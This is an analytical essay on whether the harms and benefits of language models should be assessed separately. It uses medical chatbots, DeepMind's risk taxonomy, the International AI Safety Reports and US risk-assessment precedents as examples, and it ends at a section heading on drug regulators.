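# Studying the risks of language models apart from their benefits

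## Risk assessment, benefit assessment and cost-benefit analysis

A language model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. This lets it answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. Researchers can study the social harms of language models, the benefits, or both at once. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, catalogued the harms and left the benefits to separate work. Judging whether it is sound to separate them requires a few concepts from risk analysis, economics and science policy. A single decision can introduce most of these concepts.

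### Offering a model that answers medical questions

Deciding whether to offer the public a language model that answers medical questions involves identifying the harms, identifying the benefits, and weighing them against each other. OpenAI made such a decision when, on July 23, 2026, it began letting US users connect their medical records and fitness data to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week already ask ChatGPT health questions. The company expects the feature to help people compare new lab results with earlier ones, prepare for appointments, and avoid having to keep explaining the same history. It also acknowledges that ChatGPT can make mistakes and does not replace a medical professional.

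Some of the work on harms has been done for an earlier version of the product, ChatGPT Health, which came out in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety evaluation of that version. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues took 60 cases written by clinicians, varied each in 16 ways, and compared the chatbot's advice on urgency with the judgment of three physicians. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the chatbot did well on moderately urgent cases, but rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent. These figures are for written cases and the January version. OpenAI says that the model it offered free users in July was better at recognising when someone needs urgent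 care.

Benefits need studies of their own, because a model's medical knowledge is a poor guide to how much it helps people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search and their own knowledge. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one than they did. Chatbot users left out symptoms and often failed to take up correct suggestions. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, so the size of the gap may have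 changed, but benefits still need to be measured with people using the models.

Other trials did find some benefits. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2,069 patients either did or did not talk to a chatbot called PreA, which took their history and wrote a referral report, before seeing a specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it, and the PreA users found communication easier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* had a less clear result. It covers 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan primary care facilities, whose clinicians worked with or without a language model. The trial found no sign that the model caused harm, but also no significant fall in treatment failure, which occurred in 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0%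 without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure with the model were 0.77 times those in the control group, with an uncertainty range of 0.55 to 1.08, which allows for a sizeable benefit or a slight harm. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the tool was safe, but does not show whether it was worth having.

Weighing benefits against risks is partly a question of what people should value, so no trial can determine how many missed emergencies, if any, a minute saved at each of a million consultations would justify. The factual part is also difficult, because the result depends on what the model is compared with. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested models on questions that physicians had sent to specialists. Depending on the model, following the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while doing nothing carried the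 same potential in 37%. But doing nothing is rarely the real alternative, since the physician might have waited for the specialist or looked the problem up. A decision's *baseline* is what would happen without it, and the same model can look harmful or beneficial depending on which baseline the analyst picks.

### From a list of harms to a decision

Risk analysts define a risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, which is narrower than the everyday sense of anything that might go wrong. Medical evaluators already score chatbots this way. *HealMed* (2026), an evaluation of language models in medicine across several languages, includes a five-point scale on which raters judge the "extent and likelihood of possible harm" if someone relies on an answer. A score of 5 means no foreseeable harm or a very low likelihood of it, and a score of 1 means possible death or a high likelihood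 of serious harm.

The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply. If a model's answer could lead to several different harms, each with a probability *p* and a severity *s*, the expected harm is the sum of the products:

expected harm = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ

If one piece of advice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of depriving a patient of 1,000 days of healthy life, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of depriving them of a single day, both have an expected loss of 0.1 days, but many people would not treat them as equal. That is a good reason to report likelihood and severity separately as well as together. Wu and colleagues do this by counting how often severe errors occur and also computing an overall score in which severe errors weigh more than mild ones.

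A *risk taxonomy* classifies possible harms without estimating their total size. It is a useful step before any of this arithmetic, because researchers have to identify a harm before they can measure it. In the DeepMind report, for example, Weidinger and colleagues sort 21 risks into six areas, with bad medical advice as an example under misinformation. They mark each risk as "observed" or "anticipated" to show whether anyone has already seen the harm occur, but they do not estimate how many patients a given chatbot will mislead, or how badly.

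*Risk assessment* is the study of what harms could occur, how likely and severe they are, and whom they would affect. The Mount Sinai evaluation covers part of this for the medical chatbot by measuring how often it misjudges urgency on a set of test cases. Estimating the risk to the public would also require knowing how many users have an emergency when they ask, how many of them follow the advice, and how any delay in care affects them. Multiplying 52% by 300 million weekly users would not give a meaningful estimate, because most health questions are presumably not about emergencies and the sixty written cases are not a sample of what people ask.

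*Benefit assessment* is the matching study of what good a technology could do, how likely and how large that good is, and who would receive it. The last question matters because benefits may differ between groups. Bean and colleagues found that chatbots gave members of the public no measurable help, whereas Wu and colleagues found in a randomized study of 101 physicians that those with access to an AI model wrote better management plans than those without. The tasks and models differed, so the two studies don't cleanly compare laypeople with doctors. But anyone assessing the benefits of "medical chatbots" would have to say whose benefits they mean.

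The line between the two kinds of assessment is also less sharp than you would expect from their definitions. Errors of omission, where a model fails to recommend something the patient needs, made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues counted. In medicine, such an omission counts as a harm because it leaves the patient worse off than good care would have. Someone who classed omissions as lost benefits instead would report a much safer set of models from the same answers. The study's expert raters also scored each possible action by how far its benefit outweighs its harm, so they were already weighing benefits against harms before anyone counted the errors.

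A *decision* requires more than an assessment. Given the same assessment, one company might withdraw the chatbot, another might restrict it to doctors, and a third might keep it and refer anyone who mentions chest pain to an emergency number. They can use the assessment to see what each option would probably do, but to choose, they also have to judge how much remaining harm is tolerable, who may impose it on whom, and what would make it worthwhile. People who agree on every number can still disagree about these judgments.

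### Cost-benefit analysis

The best-known method for this weighing is *cost-benefit analysis*, which comes from economics. It compares all the gains and losses from a decision, relative to what would happen otherwise, on one scale, usually money. The decision passes if the gains are larger. Since nearly every decision hurts somebody, economists needed a reason to let one person's gain offset another's loss. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped everyone who bought bread. If ten million users of the medical chatbot each gain something worth $5 to them, while a hundred follow bad advice and each suffer a loss worth $200,000, the gains come to $50 million and the losses to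 $20 million, so the chatbot passes. But nobody has to compensate the hundred. The textbook section *2.4 Efficiency* identifies this as the criterion's drawback, since the compensation "is potential and may never be realized".

### Responsible innovation

Cost-benefit analysis evaluates whether to go ahead with an existing proposal. *Responsible innovation* is an approach to research and technology that starts earlier, while the people involved can still change what they are making. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) set out an influential version of it, a framework with four dimensions, in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*. They developed the framework partly by working with one of the first major research projects on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, where researchers could hardly wait for the consequences before dealing with them.

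- **Anticipation** means thinking systematically about what a technology might do, including effects that nobody intends. The developers of a medical chatbot would ask what happens when a frightened person with half the relevant facts uses it at night, as well as how it scores on a licensing exam.
- **Reflexivity** means that researchers and institutions examine their own assumptions and motives. A company might notice, for instance, that it has been treating correct answers as if they were the same thing as healthier patients.
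- **Inclusion** means bringing in the people whom the technology will affect, early enough for them to make a difference. The developers of PreA designed it together with local stakeholders, and it outperformed a version of the same model that had extra training on local medical dialogues.
- **Responsiveness** means changing course in light of what the other three turn up. OpenAI did this in a modest way when it learned that more than 70% of its early testers' health conversations took place outside the special health area, and moved the feature into ordinary chats. Responsiveness in the full sense would also include being willing to narrow a product or drop it.

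The framework does not produce a number, and two groups of developers could work carefully through all four dimensions and still reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot. It does set the range of questions they have to face, which goes beyond safety. Owen (2014), in *Towards a Framework for Responsible Innovation*, says that this range covers the purposes of innovation as well as how to proceed under ignorance and uncertainty. Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, likewise insist on reflection about both products and purposes. Developers of a medical chatbot must therefore ask what it is for, who wants it, and whether patients actually have the problem it addresses, as well as whether it will hurt anyone.

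A claim about a technology's purpose is also a claim about its benefits. Saying that a chatbot exists to help people without easy access to a doctor, for example, implies that it will do them some good. Responsible innovation calls for examining that claim too, so leaving benefits out of a study needs justification if the study is presented as a contribution to responsible innovation. Weidinger and colleagues present their study this way and accept that a full ethical evaluation has to weigh both benefits and risks, but they leave the benefits for others to study.

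The debate is about whether researchers can assess the risks and benefits of language models in separate studies, and combine the results later, without distorting the judgment they are trying to reach. None of the positions requires believing that benefits don't matter. One is that researchers should assess risks first and leave benefits to a separate study, to be combined with theirs afterwards. Another is that they should assess risks and benefits together from the start. The third is that society should set limits on some harms that no benefit can override, whatever order the studies are done in.

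## The case for assessing risks first and on their own

Assessing risks first is what Weidinger and colleagues did in 2021, though they hardly argue for it.

### The scope of the DeepMind report

Weidinger and colleagues limit their paper to the risks of language models. They don't discuss beneficial applications, survey possible uses, or perform a full cost-benefit analysis. Nor do they attempt a full ethical evaluation, "which must weigh both the potential benefits and risks of a given technology". They say in a section on limitations near the start, and again near the end, that the benefits need separate analysis. That work would point researchers and developers to opportunities and make it possible to assess the technology's overall social impact. They also see "tremendous potential" in the technology, so hostility to it doesn't explain why they leave out its benefits.

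*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* leaves benefits out of its scope, along with harms from training the models, harms from models that also handle images or control robots, and harms that would require capabilities several years off. But it describes benefits, unlike the other excluded topics, as half of what a full evaluation must weigh. It calls its taxonomy "the first step in a broader framework of responsible innovation" without explaining why this step should come first. In a post on its language model research, DeepMind presented mapping risks and researching mitigations as part of staying "cautious and thoughtful". That explains why a company would study risks, but not why it would study them apart from benefits, so readers have to reconstruct the argument for doing so before they can judge it.

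The report still discusses benefits in places. One of the risks it covers is that people without good internet access, suitable hardware or the necessary skills will miss out on the benefits of language models, and nobody can describe that harm without some idea of what the benefits are. The report also notes that a model which imitates artists without infringing their copyright may hurt them and still do a lot of social good, by giving more people access to creative and educational material. It treats how much environmental harm from energy use is justified as an open question, and mentions cost-benefit projections as one way to approach it.

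In 2022 the group turned the report into a conference paper, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), and dropped both passages on benefits. A new section on scope again excludes training, specific applications and models that combine language with vision or robotics, but it doesn't list benefits among the exclusions. The remark about the social good that imitation might do is also gone. In the introduction, they still write that innovators should "anticipate, reflect upon, and evaluate the benefits and risks" of a technology. Readers therefore learn that responsible innovation covers both, but the paper gives a "comprehensive taxonomy" of risks without noting that it leaves out benefits.

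### Risks in the model, benefits in the product

Some of a language model's faults exist before anyone has decided what to use it for. Weidinger and colleagues trace the risks in their report to the points where they arise. Models leak private information and reproduce stereotypes because both were in the training text. They produce falsehoods partly because a likely sentence need not be true. A researcher needs only the model to test for all three. Weidinger and colleagues report in the 2022 paper that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, output phone numbers and email addresses from web pages in its training data without any malicious prompting. It would have had this fault whether it was used in a hospital or a video game. Its benefits, however, depended on what people built with it, and in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, few people had built much.

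This is a good reason for starting with risks, but it applies to only about half of the taxonomy. Some risks, such as fraud, arise only when a user deliberately uses the model to do harm. Others come from conversational products, where people may put too much trust in a program that sounds human. The environmental harm from running a model depends on how many people use it, and may matter more than the harm from training. Weidinger and colleagues cite a claim by Amazon's cloud business that 90% of the demand for machine learning on its servers comes from running models. The severity of a falsehood also depends on whether somebody relies on it, so the same sentence giving a wrong dose can be more harmful in a medical chatbot than in a detective story.

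Some benefits are also decided before there is a product. The choice of training languages, for instance, determines which groups of people stand to gain from a model, as the 2021 report also points out. Researchers can usefully look for hazards at this stage, while the training data can still be cleaned up. But the size of a risk depends on the application, much as the size of a benefit does. And now that hundreds of millions of people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, it is much harder to argue that the applications are too hypothetical to study.

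Studies of risks and studies of benefits also seem to need different evidence and different people, which is another reason to keep them separate. Finding private data in a model's output takes knowledge of computer security, while testing whether a chatbot shortens medical consultations takes a clinical trial. Weidinger and colleagues already drew on computer science, linguistics and the social sciences, and they wanted more, including ethnography like two researchers' work on predictive policing in New Delhi. To cover the benefits too, they would have needed specialists in medicine, education, software and every other field where someone expects a language model to help.

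The point about workload is fair, but differences in expertise are a better argument for separate studies of security, medicine and employment than for separate studies of harm and benefit. The Kenyan trial of a language model in primary care looked for harm and benefit in the same patients, and running it twice would have gained nothing. The same is true of jobs. Weidinger and colleagues describe a good scenario, in which automation frees employees for more valuable work and their wages rise, and a bad one, in which employees lose their jobs or end up checking a program's output with little hope of better pay. An economist who could say how likely the bad scenario is would already know a good deal about the good one.

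### Reducing harm without knowing the total benefit

Developers can often make a model safer without knowing what it is worth. Suppose that a model brings a total benefit *B* and a total expected harm *H*, and that its developer could take a precaution which costs *c* and removes an amount *h* of the harm. Without the precaution, the net value of the model is *B* − *H*. With it, the net value is *B* − *c* − (*H* − *h*). The difference is

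[*B* − *c* − (*H* − *h*)] − [*B* − *H*] = *h* − *c*

and *B* has dropped out. The developer should take the precaution whenever it removes more harm than it costs, however useful or useless the model is otherwise. Deleting strangers' phone numbers from the training text is a precaution of this sort, since hardly anyone needs a language model to supply them. For a research group that wants to guide mitigation, which was one of the stated aims of the 2021 report, this is probably the best reason to get on with the risks.

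Assessing risks on their own works less well for precautions that also take away some of the benefit. The net gain is then the harm prevented minus the cost of the precaution and the lost benefit, *h* − *c* − *b*, so someone has to estimate *b*. A filter that costs 1 unit to build and prevents 10 units of harm leaves people 5 units better off if it also blocks useful answers worth 4 units, but 31 units worse off if those answers are worth 40. A team that looked only at harm could not tell these cases apart.

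One precaution in Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy is to build models that don't answer questions in sensitive domains, to prevent harm from bad medical or legal information. In a medical chatbot, this would prevent the harm but also make the chatbot useless. They also warn that methods for reducing toxic speech have made models work less well for marginalised groups, so developers should consider the whole range of risks to avoid reducing one at the expense of another. The same advice applies to reducing a risk at the expense of a benefit, though they don't make that point.

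Estimating *b* is still a much smaller job than a full benefit assessment. The developer has to find out which useful answers the filter blocks, and can ignore whatever the filter leaves alone. Developers do have to estimate the total benefit when they are deciding whether to release the model at all, because the alternative is to have neither *B* nor *H*. They can therefore learn a lot from a study of risks alone about how to improve a model they are going to release anyway, but much less about whether they should release it.

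### People who are not customers, and readers who disagree

Some of the people a language model harms never use it, such as someone whose address a neighbour once posted online, a pensioner who receives a scam that a model made more convincing, or a novelist whose readers now settle for an imitation. A company presenting a new product thinks first of its customers. It explains what they will gain and, if it is honest, what could go wrong for them. It can easily overlook people who aren't customers, because they pay nothing, write no reviews and often can't tell that a model contributed to their trouble. Researchers who study only the risks have no product to present, and they would look careless if they forgot these people.

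How well a separate assessment of risks works depends on who writes it. Weidinger and colleagues wrote theirs at DeepMind, which develops language models itself. They give a practical reason why developers should assess the risks: only a few groups had access to the underlying models at the time, and research was turning into products so quickly that outsiders had little chance to anticipate problems. This makes a developer's assessment useful, perhaps indispensable, but its writers still work for a company with an interest in the models, even when they cover the risks in a separate document.

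Marginalized people can gain from a technology as well as lose. The 2021 report mentions people who cannot read or who have learning disabilities, who could benefit considerably from language technology. They are seldom the most profitable customers. If marketers overlook them because they have little money, and risk assessors overlook their gains because benefits are out of scope, nobody counts what they could gain from the model or what they would lose if a developer withdrew it. Concern for third parties is therefore a reason to check systematically whose benefits and harms have been left out.

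Separate findings on risks and benefits also help readers who disagree about values. Suppose imitation by language models harms artists by 30 units and benefits the public by 50. A report that gave only the net gain of 20 would not help a reader who thinks a loss of livelihood should count double. With both figures, that reader can calculate a net loss of 10. Such disagreement is common. Weidinger and colleagues point out that people hold different views on what counts as unacceptably toxic speech, and they want a broad range of people to have a say in how well a model must perform before anyone uses it.

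But readers only need harms and benefits to be *reported* separately, which a joint study can do in two columns. The argument is a reason not to publish a single net figure, but it doesn't settle whether one team or two should do the research. It also depends on the figures for harm being free of the value judgments that readers want to make for themselves. American regulators had already found, with toxic chemicals, how hard it is to keep those judgments out.

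### The 1983 report on risk assessment

In the 1970s, US agencies were regulating more and more chemicals that might cause cancer, often on little evidence, and their decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde led to bitter disputes. Congress asked for a study of how to make the science behind such decisions more reliable and objective. The result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which considered, among other things, whether to separate risk analysis from policymaking and whether a single organisation should do the analysis for every agency.

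The committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management, as the National Academies explain in their summary of the report. *Risk assessment* uses the available facts to define how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. *Risk management* weighs the policy options and selects one, using the risk assessment, engineering data, and social, economic and political concerns. The committee divided risk assessment into four steps, which carry over fairly well from chemicals to the medical chatbot.

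| Step | Question about a chemical | Question about a medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Does the substance cause the illness? | Does the chatbot's advice cause people to put off care they need? |
| Dose-response assessment | How does the chance of illness rise with exposure? | How does the chance of harm rise as people rely on the advice more? |
| Exposure assessment | How many people come into contact with the substance, and with how much of it? | How many people with an urgent condition ask the chatbot about it? |
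| Risk characterisation | How large is the risk, and how uncertain? | How many people come to harm, and how uncertain is that number? |

A catalogue of harms like DeepMind's belongs mostly to the first step, hazard identification. That was acceptable by the standards of 1983, when the National Academies counted qualitative findings as risk assessment because an agency cannot always put a number on a risk. D. Warner North, who had served on the 1983 committee, noted in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that an assessment might stop after hazard identification.

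Above all, the committee wanted a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and choosing what to do about them. In practice, an agency should write down its risk assessment, have outside scientists review it, and publish it before deciding. A manufacturer or a consumer group could then see whether it disagreed with the science or with the decision.

The committee advised against creating separate agencies. According to the National Academies' summary of its reasoning, the basic problem was that scientists knew too little about the hazards, and reorganising the assessors would not change that. A separate organisation would also respond more slowly to regulators' needs, and setting it up would be very disruptive, with uncertain benefits. The distinction between assessing risks and deciding what to do about them "does not imply that they should be isolated from each other", because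 assessors and decision-makers need to talk to each other. According to the National Research Council, North thought one could argue that practice had since separated the two too much, a concern that later committees of the Council took up.

The committee also acknowledged that judgment enters a risk assessment before anyone weighs the risks against the benefits. Suppose that a substance causes tumours at high doses. To predict its effects at the much lower doses that people normally encounter, an assessor has to choose a mathematical curve that connects the two, and the data may fit several. The committee called such choices *risk assessment policy*. It wanted agencies to settle them in advance, in written guidelines, so that nobody could choose a curve to suit a particular case. If an assessor makes three cautious choices and each triples the estimate, the final figure is 27 times what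 it would have been otherwise. That figure is not directly comparable with a best guess of the benefits, because it is deliberately cautious. Readers can therefore use a risk assessment to do their own weighing only if the assessors disclose these choices along with their findings.

The 1983 report is a weaker precedent for DeepMind's arrangement than it first looks. The committee separated finding facts from making decisions, whereas Weidinger and colleagues separated harms from benefits. How many patients a chatbot helps is as much a question of fact as how many it misleads, so by the committee's reasoning assessors should study both. The agencies also had legal authority to regulate and a decision to make after the assessment, and they considered economic concerns at that point if not earlier. When a research group publishes a list of the risks of language models, there may be no one who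 goes on to make such a decision.

### The International AI Safety Reports

The best-known international review of AI risks divides the work much as DeepMind did. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it and led 96 experts on the first full edition, published in January 2025. They included a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The report addresses three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist to reduce them. It "does not aim to comprehensively assess all possible societal impacts of AI", and its introduction includes the "many potential benefits" among the impacts it leaves aside.

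Unlike the DeepMind report, the introduction gives a reason for focusing on risk, which is that people will be able to enjoy the benefits of AI fully and safely only if somebody manages the risks. The word "safely" makes this close to true by definition. The argument does show why risks deserve study, but it would work equally well in the introduction to a report on both risks and benefits.

After the report was written, OpenAI announced that a model called o3 had done far better on tests than earlier models. Bengio concluded in a late note that policymakers will often have to weigh the potential benefits and risks of imminent advances without much scientific evidence. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves the weighing to governments, as the committee of 1983 would have wanted, but the evidence it gives them is mainly about risks.

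Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which each had a section in the 2025 edition. The opening pages do not repeat the 2025 sentence about not assessing all societal impacts. Instead, the executive summary acknowledges that general-purpose AI "can also deliver significant benefits" in fields including healthcare, scientific research and education, and adds that people must manage the risks to realise its full potential.

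Their reason for the new scope is better than the old one. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. The dilemma is worst where scientists know least, so a careful review of the evidence is most useful there, which is a convincing reason to concentrate on the frontier. It is a weaker reason to leave out the benefits found there, because those are uncertain too. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release do not reliably predict a system's "real-world utility or risk".

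The report is meant to complement broader assessments, including that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whereas Weidinger and colleagues did not name any companion to their work. The broader concerns it lists are human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. These are mostly further ways in which AI could do harm, and the report leaves open whether anyone will study the benefits of frontier systems in a form that governments could compare with its findings on risk.

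### If nobody writes the companion study

Leaving benefits to a separate study makes sense as long as somebody carries it out. Otherwise a choice about the scope of one document can become a habit. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues told readers of their taxonomy twice that work on benefits was needed, but the version they published a year later didn't mention it. They may have cut the caveat simply because a sixteen-page conference paper has less room than a long report. But a researcher who models the next taxonomy on the shorter version will find nothing there to suggest that the benefits still need to be studied.

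The habit of studying risks apart from benefits could cause two problems. Officials who see only a list of harms may restrict a chatbot that would have helped more people than it hurt. Or a company may publish a thorough study of risks, take credit for responsible innovation, and make claims about benefits only in its advertising, where no researcher checks them. The second problem gets less attention but may be more likely, because companies will keep making claims about benefits whether or not researchers study them.

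Researchers do study benefits, for example in trials of medical chatbots. But each trial has its own model, patients and baseline, and nobody designed the trials to match the entries in a risk taxonomy. Anyone combining trial results with a taxonomy has to work out afterwards whether the two concern the same product.

The objection doesn't rule out studying risks and benefits separately, but anyone who does so must say who will do the other half, which models and uses it will cover, and which decision will wait for both. The 1983 committee could largely take this for granted, since the regulators who would use a risk assessment already had a decision to make. A developer could create the same situation by holding back a medical chatbot until it had published one study of the patients the chatbot helps and another of the patients it might mislead.

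## The case for assessing risks and benefits together

When a developer withholds a medical chatbot, people avoid its harms but also lose its benefits. Suppose that in a year the chatbot would have prevented 300 serious illnesses by sending people to a doctor in time, and caused 100 by telling people to wait. Withholding it leaves 200 more people seriously ill than releasing it would have. A team that studied only the risks would report the 100 illnesses, and even if that figure were exactly right, its readers would think that withholding the chatbot had protected people.

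### The good that caution forgoes

When a study covers only the harms of a familiar technology, readers automatically take its benefits into account. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) describes a Harvard study of more than 30,000 records from over 50 hospitals in New York State. The reviewers found that medical care had injured the patient in 3.7% of hospitalisations and killed the patient in about 0.5%, or one in 200. That rate would be shocking for a consumer product, but people don't call for hospitals to close, because they know that illnesses such as appendicitis can be fatal without treatment. Readers lack this kind of knowledge about a new technology, so they are more likely to judge it by its harms alone.

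The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts weak versions of the principle, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration's rule that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. He objects to strong versions, which prohibit an activity until its proponents show that it presents no appreciable risk, because a prohibition can also kill people by depriving them of the activity's "opportunity benefits". Long testing of new medicines, for example, protects some patients from bad drugs but delays good drugs for others. If regulators also applied the strong principle to their own decisions, it would forbid both the activity and the ban.

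In Sunstein's view, people find the precautionary principle workable only because they consider some of the relevant effects and not others. One form of this is *tradeoff neglect*, in which people notice the harms of a practice but overlook its benefits. A report that excludes benefits from its scope gives readers the same partial view, although its writers avoid the error themselves because they know what they left out.

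Sunstein gives the example of the Clinton administration's plan to lower the limit on arsenic in US drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, which would cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives. He also cites two estimates of how many deaths the expense of regulation causes, one for every $7.25 million or one for every $15 million. Researchers dispute this effect, and Sunstein endorses neither figure, but they imply that a $200 million rule would cause between 13 and 28 deaths a year. The stricter limit would be worth having on either estimate if it saved 112 lives, but it might do more harm than good if it saved 5. A better study of arsenic's toxicity would therefore help a great deal, but only someone who had also looked at the cost would know how much its result mattered.

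Sunstein advises regulators to use a "wide rather than narrow viewscreen" and doesn't propose a rival principle. A wide view can also favour precaution, because, as Sunstein notes, some regulations have ancillary benefits: they reduce risks they were not aimed at. An appraisal that counted the benefits forgone under a rule but missed these ancillary ones would be biased against the rule. A wide view can also count against a product. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used their ordinary methods were better at naming a relevant condition than people who used a chatbot, so on that evidence withholding the chatbots would not have made participants less accurate.

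### Reducing one risk and raising another

Precautions can also create new harms. In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener distinguish a measure's *target risk*, the danger it is meant to reduce, from its *countervailing risks*, the dangers it increases. In a case Sunstein discusses, a ban on nuclear power removes the risk of a nuclear accident but may lead a country to burn more coal.

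Car airbags are a good example because there are counts of both the lives they saved and the deaths they caused. By 1997, according to US government figures that Wiener cites, driver's-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The driver's airbag had saved about 79 people for each one it killed, and the passenger's airbag about 5. Judged by deaths alone, the passenger's airbag would seem only somewhat more dangerous than the driver's.

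A less forceful passenger airbag would kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. Graham and Wiener describe such choices with a *risk protection frontier*, a curve showing the best combinations of protection against two risks that a society can get from its present resources and technology. Weakening the airbag is a move along the curve. A "smart" airbag that saves more adults and kills fewer children pushes the curve outward. Developers of a medical chatbot face a similar choice. A filter that blocks doubtful answers along with useful ones moves them along the curve, whereas a chatbot that asked about missing symptoms before giving advice might give fewer bad answers and more useful ones. A team that measured only bad advice could easily prefer the filter, because a chatbot that doesn't answer gives no bad advice.

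A risk assessor with a broad enough remit could count both the lives an airbag saves and the lives it takes, because both are matters of safety, but that assessor would in effect be studying risks and benefits together. Wiener gives the example of asbestos, which causes cancer and was also the ideal lining for car brakes. If a ban leads to worse brakes and more deaths on the road, an analyst can class those deaths as a risk of the ban or as a lost benefit of asbestos. Even a risk study that counted them all would leave out benefits unrelated to safety, such as the time that patients save.

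The argument is easy to overuse, since almost anyone who dislikes a regulation can think of a countervailing risk. Wiener offers the examples to show how common such trade-offs are, without vouching for each one. Wiener also considers it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm overall. A countervailing risk also has to be measured against a baseline. Workers who clean up toxic waste may get hurt, but they would have faced some risk in another job, so only the difference between the two risks should be counted.

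Looking for trade-offs also takes time and money. Wiener therefore wants institutions to minimise the combined burden of analysing side effects and of the mistakes that come from ignoring them. By that standard, developers still don't need to study benefits before deleting phone numbers from the training text, but they do before releasing a medical chatbot to millions of people.

### Starting from the decision

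A 1983 report by the US National Research Council distinguished risk assessment from risk management. The Council later changed its account of how the two should work together in *Understanding Risk* (National Academies Press, 1996). In the closing chapter, *Principles for Risk Characterization*, the committee asks analysts to get the science right and also to get "the right science". Their work should be competent, and it should answer the questions that people need answered in order to choose. An excellent study of how a chatbot performs on licensing exams could fail to answer those questions if the decision is about people who have no doctor.

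The committee also objected to the common practice of studying only the few kinds of harm that meet the analysts' definition of risk. It argued that which outcomes are relevant depends on the decision, and that no definition can settle this beforehand. An assessment should include social, economic and ethical outcomes when the people concerned need to know about them. If an outcome matters but nobody can analyse it systematically, the assessors should still discuss it, or readers may assume that its risk is zero. The committee was mainly concerned with neglected harms, but readers can also wrongly assume that a benefit is zero when an assessment leaves it out.

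A later committee went further in the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008; final version 2009), proposing that agencies change the order of their questions about a possible hazard. Agencies traditionally began by asking how likely and how serious the harm was. The committee wanted them to ask first what they could do about the hazard, usually including doing nothing, and then what they would need to know to compare the options.

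The process has three phases. In the first, decision-makers, assessors and other interested people define the problem and list the options. In the second, assessors plan and carry out the risk assessment, then check whether it helps distinguish the options. If it doesn't, they plan again. In the third, the decision-makers choose an option after considering the benefits, costs and uncertainties of each. For the medical chatbot, the options might be to release it to everyone, release it only to clinicians, have it refer possible emergencies to a phone line, or withhold it. The assessors would then estimate how many emergencies people miss under each option, including withholding it, since people without the chatbot miss emergencies too.

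The committee wanted this change for practical reasons. The report's summary describes an assessment of the solvent trichloroethylene that had begun in the 1980s and was not due to finish until 2010. Some assessments also produced results that regulators could not use to weigh benefits against costs. For health effects other than cancer, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) typically calculated a *reference dose*, an amount of a chemical that is probably without appreciable risk. A reference dose marks the line between safety and possible harm, but it does not show how many people will fall ill at twice that dose, which a regulator needs to know to judge whether a lower limit would be worth its cost. The committee asked the EPA to redefine the reference dose to express how much risk a given share of the population faces. The assessors' science may have been sound, but their results were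 less useful for the later comparison because they had worked without it in mind.

Neither report rejects separate risk assessment. The National Research Council kept the distinction between assessing risks and managing them, and insisted that managers' preferences must not influence the assessors' calculations. But it rejected the idea that assessors should know nothing about the decision, which it regarded as a misreading of the 1983 report. In *Science and Decisions*, "benefits" mostly means the improvements in health and the environment that come from an intervention, such as fewer illnesses under a stricter limit. A chemical's benefits to its users come in mainly when an agency considers what the intervention would cost. The two reports therefore strongly support designing a study of risks around a decision, but they give less direct support to the view that a technology's benefits deserve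 equal space in the same study.

### How drug regulators put both in one document

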